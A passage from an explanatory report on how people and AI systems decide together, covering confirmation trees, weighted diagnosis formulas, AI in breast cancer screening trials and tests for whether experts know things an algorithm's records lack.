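| Only the AI right at first | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Only the person right at first | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| All disagreements | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

The tree therefore offers less protection when the AI is wrong. It was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice in those cases, but 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. If these differences held elsewhere, the tree would be more accurate overall wherever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

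In Berger and colleagues' analysis, how people with AI advice could match the tree depends on whether they give the advice too little weight or follow it in the wrong cases. With the hotel reviews, they could have matched the tree by accepting more advice, because the AI was 87% accurate and they were 51% accurate on their own. With the book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, so they would have needed to get much better at recognising its mistakes.

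The tree fails when people do little better than chance, as on the hotel reviews, because the second person's decision is then close to a coin toss. With *p* at 51% and *a* at 87%, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only 69%. Participants who saw the AI's answer and knew how accurate it was beat the tree by about six percentage points. In 16 comparisons with advice that came with explanations or similar information, the tree was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three in which it was worse all used hotel reviews.

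The tree also does not reliably achieve complementary team performance. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the AI alone and with a three-person vote on six datasets. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. People's errors were correlated, so two people who contradicted the AI were less likely to be right than the formula above predicts.

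A hospital can influence which mistakes remain by changing how readily the AI reports a tumour. If the AI reports one on every scan, the tree works like the earlier rule, and a report from either person is enough. If the AI never reports one, both people have to find a tumour. Settings in between give intermediate mixes of errors.

The second person's accuracy also matters. In five of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues could compare the same people with and without advice. When the first person was in the least accurate third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points if the second person was in the most accurate third, but did one point worse if the second person was also in the least accurate third. A hospital would therefore benefit from having junior doctors judge every case and its best doctors judge only the disagreements.

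### Combining ranked diagnoses with a formula

A medical diagnosis is harder to combine than a yes-or-no answer because there are thousands of possible diseases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, developed a formula for this. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, with 40,762 responses from physicians, and gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The procedure has four steps:

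1. Each doctor and each model lists possible diagnoses, with the most likely first.
2. Software matches different names for the same disease, using a standard medical vocabulary.
3. Each diagnosis on a list receives a score equal to the weight of the doctor or model divided by the diagnosis's rank on that list.
4. The software adds up the scores and ranks the diagnoses by their totals.

Suppose two doctors each have a weight of 1, a model has a weight of 1.2, and each lists two diagnoses for a patient with chest pain:

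| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Model | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Pericarditis | – | – | 1st | 1.2 |
| Pneumonia | 1st | – | – | 1.0 |
| Heart failure | – | 1st | – | 1.0 |

The group's answer is pulmonary embolism, although nobody ranked it first.

Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. A right answer raised a participant's weight, and raised it more when others in the group were wrong. All doctors shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Groups with equal weights still generally did better than individual doctors or models, so a hospital without good records could start with equal weights.

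Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, and the five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors. But adding one doctor improved every model. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, so they achieved complementary team performance.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34–54% of cases. A single doctor listed it in 30–38% of those cases, most often in first place, and a group of five doctors listed it in 55–65% of them. Single doctors missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31–51% of those.

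When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to choose the same wrong diagnosis than two models were. Wrong answers are therefore spread across many diseases, while right answers all add to the score of the correct one. Yes-or-no questions don't have this advantage, because two wrong answers are always the same.

The gains may be smaller in practice. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded the most routine and the most difficult ones, and the researchers regard their results as an upper bound. The models tested were also far weaker than today's. Adding a doctor helped the best of them least, so it would probably help a current model less.

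### Labour, time and responsibility

Recording a judgement first requires no extra staff, but the tree does. On average across the ten datasets, the tree needed a second person in 34 of every 100 cases and produced about 4.5 more correct answers per 100 cases than AI advice did. It therefore took roughly eight extra human judgements to avoid each error. This ratio was between six and seven for predicting rearrest and about 22 for non-experts assessing colon lesions. The tree could save labour in fields that already pay for two readers, such as breast screening.

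These procedures can also slow decisions down. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case when they started with the AI and 688 when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the average for answering first rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. With the tree, a patient may have to wait for the second doctor. When two people check a decision, the EDPS recommends that they work in parallel if speed matters and one after the other if there is time to deliberate.

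Responsibility is clearest with the tree, because at least one person has always given the final answer independently. A formula may produce a result that no doctor would have chosen, like the pulmonary embolism above. If it is wrong, each doctor can point out that her first choice was different. The hospital could ask a doctor to review and sign each result, but she would then see an answer before giving her own, and anchoring would return.

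Barot argues that the organisation using a system and the company that designed it should share responsibility, partly because giving staff more discretion also exposes them to more blame. The EDPS warns against scapegoating operators and recommends investigating why the whole process allowed an error. Both positions are reasonable, but neither settles who should answer to the patient when a formula has combined several people's judgements.

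### Untested choices

In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that research has concentrated on explanations, trust and screen design, and has often overlooked other choices that affect how well people and AI decide together. They group these choices into six elements: the social and technical setting, assumptions about how people make decisions, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction between them, and the evaluation of the results. They based the list on workshops and a reading of the literature, so it can help identify gaps in the evidence but does not show which choices work best.

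One such choice is the AI's role. In the tree, the AI only casts a vote, but Turchi and colleagues also describe AI systems that coach people or challenge their assumptions. After a disagreement, for example, a system could present the best case against the doctor's answer before a second doctor became involved. This might resolve some disputes without the second doctor, or it might persuade doctors to give up correct answers. The comparisons of the tree with AI advice do not test this approach.

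Designers have more choices of timing than showing the AI's answer before or after the person's. A system could first point out a finding that the doctor had not mentioned, and reveal its diagnosis only if she asked for it. It could also offer help only in certain cases, such as when she was unsure. Turchi and colleagues add that the best choice may depend on how much time people have and on whether the task is central to their work.

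They also want systems to record who contributed what, so that an institution can trace and defend its decisions, and evaluations to cover people's skills and independence as well as accuracy. The tree keeps judgements separate, which might help people stay in practice, but neither the datasets nor the deferral studies follow anyone long enough to confirm this.

They also don't show how people would behave if they knew they were part of a tree. The second person's answers came from people judging ordinary cases rather than settling disputes. In a hospital, the second doctor would know the case was disputed, and might take more care or try to guess what the AI had answered. The first doctor might take less care, knowing someone else would settle any disagreement. If these changes reduced both doctors' accuracy from 80% to 75%, a tree with an 80% accurate AI would be right in 86% of cases instead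 of 90%, assuming independent errors.

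## What did breast cancer screening find when it tried both arrangements?

Breast cancer screening shows how radiologists behave when they know that an AI system shares their work. Screening services have used AI both to read scans independently and to sort them, for hundreds of thousands of women attending ordinary appointments. The services can check many of the results, because a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer and some missed cancers later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening.

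### Ordinary double reading

In most European screening programmes, two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that screening finds 6–15% more cancers with a second reader and a procedure for settling disagreements.

At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, the two radiologists don't see each other's answers. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If either does, two radiologists hold a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall her for further tests. The first stage uses the earlier rule that a report from either judge is enough, and the discussion then removes most of the false alarms.

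In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment, so the two readings are not independent. In Britain, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), some centres review only cases on which the two readers disagree, and others review every proposed recall. The same paper reports a 30% shortage of radiologists in the country, which helps to explain the interest in replacing one of the readers.

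### An independent AI reader in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD study, which tested a supplementary arrangement at the Stockholm hospital. For 14 months, an AI system from the company Lunit read every mammogram alongside the usual two radiologists, and none of the three had access to the others' answers. If any of them flagged a scan, it went to the consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's score and the places it had marked.

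The study covered 55,581 women. Because the hospital recorded all three answers, the researchers could work out which women would have reached the discussion with other combinations of readers.

| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
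| The AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

With the AI in place of one radiologist, screening found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls. The change would have saved 55,581 readings and added 868 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the hospital would have kept more than 90% of the saving.

It is less clear whether a radiologist and the AI together did better than the AI as the only first reader. The pair found 15 more cancers but recalled 680 more women who did not have cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer. The AI alone was more accurate overall, so the pair did better only if finding one more cancer outweighs about 45 unnecessary recalls. In both arrangements, two radiologists still made the final decision about every woman flagged.

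### How the discussion treated the AI's flags

Only the AI flagged 1,898 of the women. The discussion recalled 87 of them, and 19 had cancer. Dembrower's team later compared what happened after different combinations of flags, in an analysis described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*:

| Who flagged the scan | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
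| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

After discussion, the radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman whom one radiologist had flagged as one whom only the AI had flagged. Yet among the women they recalled, those flagged only by the AI were six times as likely to have cancer. The radiologists also seem to have paid too little attention to the AI's decision not to flag a scan. When both radiologists had flagged a scan and the AI had not, they recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

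This looks like under-reliance, but the table isn't enough to prove it. The 87 women were probably the ones with the clearest signs, and nobody yet knows how many of the other 1,811 had cancer. The researchers suggest that the AI may also respond to signs that radiologists find hard to see. They plan to count interval cancers among the women cleared in the discussion, which should help distinguish between these explanations.

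The reluctance to act on the AI's flags also makes the first table harder to interpret. At least one radiologist had also flagged 227 of the 246 cancers that the AI flagged. If the AI had been the only first reader, the people in the discussion would have had only its flag and might have recalled fewer of the women with these cancers. The same problem affects the pairing of one radiologist with the AI, but less severely. Dembrower and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. When only the AI flagged a scan, the people in the discussion knew that two colleagues had found nothing, which may have made them too ready to dismiss the flag. The study cannot show which effect was larger.

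### Sorting scans by risk in southern Sweden

The MASAI trial in Skåne used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the whole trial.

In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The system also marked suspicious places on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were supposed to display the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The researchers told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

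The AI alone decides how many people should read each scan, which is a separate part of the work, so that part is complementary. The reading itself is supplementary, because a radiologist still reads every scan and the AI's score and marks address the same question as her own reading. Unlike the deferral rules described earlier, this arrangement never gives the AI the final word on a scan.

An earlier report on the first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how well the score sorted the scans in the AI group:

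| Score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The trial did not test leaving the scans that scored 1 to 7 unread, which would have been a clear complementary arrangement by cases. Doing so would have removed about two thirds of the readings and missed 6 of the 244 cancers.

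Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists, using the anchoring that other designers try to prevent. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans if they knew that cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer cancers on high-scoring scans if they knew that it was common there.

Across the whole trial, radiologists recalled only 39% of the 655 women the AI placed in the highest risk group, so they did not simply follow the AI. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group.

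The trial produced these results, with the numbers of interval cancers calculated from the published rates:

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

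AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The small increase in recalls could be due to chance. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, assuming a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour.

### Did the AI group have fewer missed cancers?

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%, with a confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The results do rule that out, but they don't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

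Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. The gain came mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening with AI, as interval cancers fell by only about 11.

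Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the remaining difference of 65 may be chance, but many of these cancers would probably have been found only after two years, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer years earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis and leads to unnecessary treatment.

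Hernström and colleagues found some reassuring evidence. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive (they had grown into surrounding tissue), and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase. The next screening round will be more informative. If the AI mainly found dangerous cancers early, fewer of them should appear then.

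The trial also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the scores and marks. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång's team is now running the same AI on the control group's scans. This will show whether radiologists who saw a low score raised fewer false alarms than those who read similar scans without one, and whether those who saw a high score missed fewer cancers.

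### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, used AI at both ends of the risk scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two features of the software, made by Vara. The first tagged scans as "normal" when the AI classified them as cancer-free with high confidence. The second, called the safety net, showed an alert when a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

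Two people still read every scan, including those tagged normal, so the tag worked as advice and did not divide the cases between people and the algorithm. The safety net was supplementary and used the judgement-first order.

In the AI group of 260,739 women, the two features led to very different results:

| | Scans | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted a safety-net alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
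| Radiologists sent a "normal" scan to consensus | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted about half of them. The accepted alerts led to 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. Overruling the normal tag was much less productive, with 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer found. Nobody knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

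After statistical adjustment, the study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were non-invasive, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant, so overdiagnosis is a greater worry in this study than in MASAI.

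Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each scan whether to use the AI, so the study was not randomised. A scan counted towards the AI group if either reader had used the AI. Before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group, but only about 8% more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists had read the scan and what the AI had predicted. Both adjustments make sense, since some radiologists recall more women than others, and the AI group contained more scans tagged normal. Other methods of adjustment gave similar results. But the findings depend heavily on the adjustments, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be.

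Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. This does not show that the tag saved time, because clear scans are probably quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not time the control group.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, which would have made the arrangement complementary. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer scans. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. The calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found in scans tagged normal, but it cannot show how many cancers both they and the AI missed.

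### Comparing the designs

The next table compares each design with ordinary double reading in the same study. For ScreenTrustCAD, the design shown is one radiologist paired with the AI.

| | ScreenTrustCAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of AI | Independent reader | Sorting, with scores and marks | Normal tags and alerts |
| Cancers found | +4% | +29% | +18% |
| Recalled without cancer | −6% | +1% | −6% |
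| Readings by radiologists | −50% | −44% | No reduction |
| Interval cancers | No comparison possible | −12%, not significant | Not reported |

All three designs found more cancers without a clear increase in false alarms. Only MASAI has measured whether fewer cancers were diagnosed later. In ScreenTrustCAD, every woman had all three readings, so the study cannot compare its procedures in this way.

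The 4% gain in ScreenTrustCAD partly reflects the threshold the researchers chose for the AI to flag a scan. Before the study began, they used old scans to set it at the level where one radiologist and the AI would find just 2% more cancers than two radiologists. A lower threshold would probably have found more cancers and sent more women to the discussion. The first row of results therefore doesn't show that sorting scans works better than adding an independent reader.

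Recall rates under ordinary double reading also differed between the studies, at 1.9% of women in MASAI, 2.9% in ScreenTrustCAD and 3.8% in PRAIM. The two Swedish studies, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, included women from the age of 40, while the German programme in PRAIM starts at 50. In the comparison groups, the second radiologist saw the first one's assessment in MASAI but not in ScreenTrustCAD.

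Each study used a different AI system, and even two versions of the same system can give different results. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a Norwegian study, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. MASAI used the older version, and under its rules a change of this size would alter which women had a second reader.

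No published trial appears to have randomly assigned women to one arrangement or the other. A direct test would use one AI system in one population. For half the women, a radiologist and the AI would read the scans independently, and for the rest, the AI would decide how many radiologists read each scan. The researchers would set the thresholds so that both groups needed about the same amount of radiologists' time, then compare false alarms and interval cancers.

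### Decisions and trials in 2026

ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and the workload fell by a third. Because these figures compare two periods, they could also reflect other changes, such as new equipment or staff.

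Experts disagree about how much the evidence shows. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper, treats MASAI as confirming that AI-supported reading has a place in the future of screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancers found, and calls for a second trial elsewhere. This caution seems justified because the results depend so much on thresholds and local practice.

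*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a simulation in which Google's AI replaced the second reader on old scans from five British screening services. Reading time fell by 32%, and the number of cancers found rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones.

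Another British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), used the AI only after human readers had finished. If the readers had decided against a recall and the AI disagreed, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marks visible. The researchers told the panel to recall women even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer. This instruction might make the panel less reluctant to act on the AI's flags than readers were in Stockholm, though it could also increase false alarms.

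In a Dutch study of a complementary arrangement, the AI deferred to radiologists on the scans it was unsure about. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 38%, with no change in recalls or cancers found. But radiologists also made more mistakes on these scans, so the rule gave them the cases on which they were least reliable.

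Larger trials are now testing supplementary arrangements. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to find out whether AI can replace the second reader. An American trial, listed in BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, plans to include 400,000 participants and collect its main results by March 2028. When radiologists in its AI group open a scan, they first see a one-page report with the AI's estimate of the risk, before they have formed an independent judgement.

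## What can people still add when the algorithm is more accurate?

A person who makes more errors than an algorithm may still notice things that the algorithm's data leave out. In the Stockholm screening study, the AI as the only first reader was more accurate overall than the AI and a radiologist together, but such a result does not show that the radiologist's reading is worthless.

### Less accurate but still informative

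*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simple model in which an outcome depends on one recorded factor and one unrecorded factor. The algorithm makes perfect use of the recorded factor. The expert notices both factors but can tell only whether each raises or lowers the outcome, not by how much.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how much longer than average its patients will stay. Test results, which are on record, add either one or five days. Having help at home shortens the stay by a day and lacking it adds a day, but nobody records whether a patient has help. The doctor knows about both factors but counts each as one day.

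| Effect of test results | Help at home | Actual extra days | Algorithm | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | No | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| +5 | Yes | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| +1 | No | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the algorithm is always wrong by one day and the doctor is wrong by two days on average. Her estimates are too low on average, but adding two days to each would still leave her wrong by two days every time. The hospital could be right about every patient by adding a day to the algorithm's prediction when the doctor's estimate is 2 and subtracting a day when it is 0. No algorithm that had only the test results could match this, because it would have to give the same prediction to two patients with the same results.

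The doctor's estimates would be useless for this purpose if they differed between such patients for irrelevant reasons. Alur and colleagues cite research showing that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after a university football team lost unexpectedly. An analyst who sees only the records cannot directly tell useful knowledge from such noise.

### A test for unrecorded knowledge

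Alur and colleagues propose a test that needs only the records, the expert's answers and the outcomes:

1. Pair cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two answers, so that each case gets the answer she gave for the other. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and note how often the swapped answers do at least as well as the real ones.

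If the expert used only the record, her answers to the two cases could just as easily have been swapped, so her real answers should do no better than the swapped ones. If the swapped answers do as well as hers in only 10 of 1,000 rounds, an expert without extra knowledge would have about a 1% chance of doing as well as she did.

The test does not require comparing the expert with an algorithm, because any algorithm gives identical records identical answers. It is weaker when the paired records differ slightly, since the expert may have responded to that difference. Using more pairs makes it easier to detect whether the expert knows something that is not in the records, but it also means accepting worse matches.

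Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard formula, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine items, such as blood pressure and pulse. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

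| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | High-risk patients admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' low accuracy partly reflects caution, because sending home someone who then bleeds is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. Even so, admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught nearly as many high-risk patients as the doctors did, with fewer admissions.

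The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine items. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. In the other pairs, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap would not have changed the number of errors. All 1,000 rounds of random swaps did worse than the doctors.

This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score did not include. They may have known whether patients were taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. But the extra knowledge affected few decisions. In the 44 pairs where a swap mattered, the doctors made 4 errors, and chance would have produced about 44. The difference of 40 errors is 2% of the 2,000 patients.

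The doctors' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. An admitted patient might receive a treatment that a similar patient at home would have managed without, which would make the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues consider this a limited problem because a different specialist usually decided on treatment, and they counted patients who came back.

### Groups that algorithms cannot separate

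Exact matching becomes impractical as records grow more detailed, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for larger groups of cases that are effectively alike for a chosen set of algorithms. Within each group, the covariance between any of these algorithms' predictions and the truth is at most a small number, α. They then check whether a person's answers still predict the truth within the group, and if so, the system uses those answers for that group.

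They prove that the best linear use of the person's answers has a squared error lower than that of any algorithm in the set by at least

4*c*² − 2α

where *c* is the covariance between the person's answers and the truth within the group. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor is right about 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. If α is zero, the algorithms can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance, for a squared error of 0.25. Giving 80% to the patients the doctor considers ill and 20% to the others reduces it to 0.16. Here *c* is 0.15, so 4*c*² is 0.09, which is exactly the improvement.

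The researchers tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in a group of 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, all eight algorithms gave the answer "collapsed" every time. The published rates imply these counts for that group:

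| | Right about the 106 with a collapsed lung | Right about the 42 without | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| First radiologist | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Second radiologist | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Third radiologist | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists did better than the algorithms in this group. They used a correlation measure that is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. By accuracy, two of the radiologists got one more case right than the algorithms and the third got nine fewer right, so handing these patients to a radiologist would have gained almost nothing.

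The radiologists' answers were still informative. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance of one fell from 72% to 49%. A 49% chance is too high for an all-clear, but it could justify another test. The comparison may slightly overstate the radiologists' accuracy, because it used other radiologists' opinions as the correct answers.

### Different information and different abilities

The emergency doctors could talk to their patients, whereas the radiologists saw the same images as the algorithms. Hemmer and colleagues call the first situation information asymmetry, in which one party has information the other lacks. In capability asymmetry, the parties differ in how well they process the same information. The researchers tested each type of asymmetry in an online experiment.

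In an experiment on information asymmetry, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. An AI model trained on houses' addresses, sizes and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms also estimated the prices. All participants saw these details, and 48 also saw a photograph of each house, which the model could not use. For each house, participants gave an estimate, saw the model's, and then gave a final estimate.

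| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People alone did much worse than the AI, even with the photograph. But when people worked with the AI, only those who had the photograph improved significantly on its estimates.

Using the closer of the participant's and the AI's estimates for each house would have reduced the AI's average error by $42,995 without the photograph and by $61,970 with it. Participants achieved 34% of the first reduction and 45% of the second. The photograph therefore let them contribute more and also seems to have helped them recognise when to do so. Both groups lost more than $11,000 of the benefit, mainly by moving away from AI estimates that were better than their own.

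To test the effect of capability asymmetry, 144 people were asked to classify 15 distorted photographs with help from one of two AI models. The researchers had trained one model in the usual way and the other, the complementary model, to do well on pictures that people found difficult. Each model alone misclassified 4 of the 15 photographs (26.7%), and people alone were wrong about 30% of the time. People were wrong 24.7% of the time with the ordinary model and 14.6% of the time with the complementary one.

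Which errors an algorithm makes can therefore matter a lot, even when the number of errors stays the same. But the researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the two models would be equally accurate and make errors on different ones. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary model was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

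### How much could a new piece of information help?

A photograph or an AI prediction is valuable to someone only if it improves on what she already uses. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this as

value of signal *V* = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

A signal is any piece of information, and *D* is the decision the person already makes. *R* is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how the information in brackets relates to the outcome and makes the best use of it.

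One of their examples is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Suppose a woman plans to leave her umbrella at home on 100 days, and it rains on 20 of them. She loses 2,000 points if she follows her plans and would lose 4,000 if she took the umbrella every day. Rain is forecast for 20 of the 100 days, and it rains on 16 of those 20. If she takes the umbrella only when rain is forecast, she carries it needlessly four times and gets wet four times, losing 600 points. The forecast therefore saves her 1,400 points. It would save her nothing if her plans already reflected it.

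Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people understood, but the researchers made the two about equally accurate. The six-fact AI had more to add by their measure, and it helped slightly more, reducing people's average error by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. Highlighting the facts behind its additional information raised the reduction to 6.9 points, while with an ordinary explanation it was 5.9. The differences were modest, although the experiment was designed to produce them.

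In an earlier experiment on detecting deepfake videos, people's own judgements captured about 15% of the value of all the available information by this measure, and the AI's predictions captured about 65%. The judgements of people who had seen those predictions captured only about 30%. Someone making the best possible use of these people's final answers would therefore have done worse than someone making the best possible use of the AI's predictions alone.

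### Training a language model to find what a recommendation misses

People may also overlook useful information in front of them. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to point it out. The model takes a text, such as a radiologist's report, and an existing recommendation, such as a risk estimate from software that analyzed only the X-ray. It lists findings in the text that the recommendation does not reflect.

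Training starts with another language model, which lists the findings in the texts and marks which texts contain each one. A statistical model then estimates how the findings and the recommendation together relate to the outcome. For each case, the researchers select the smallest set of findings that would improve the decision most, and the model being trained learns from these examples. In a final stage of trial and error, it receives a reward in proportion to how much its findings improve the decision, and none for findings that are not in the text.

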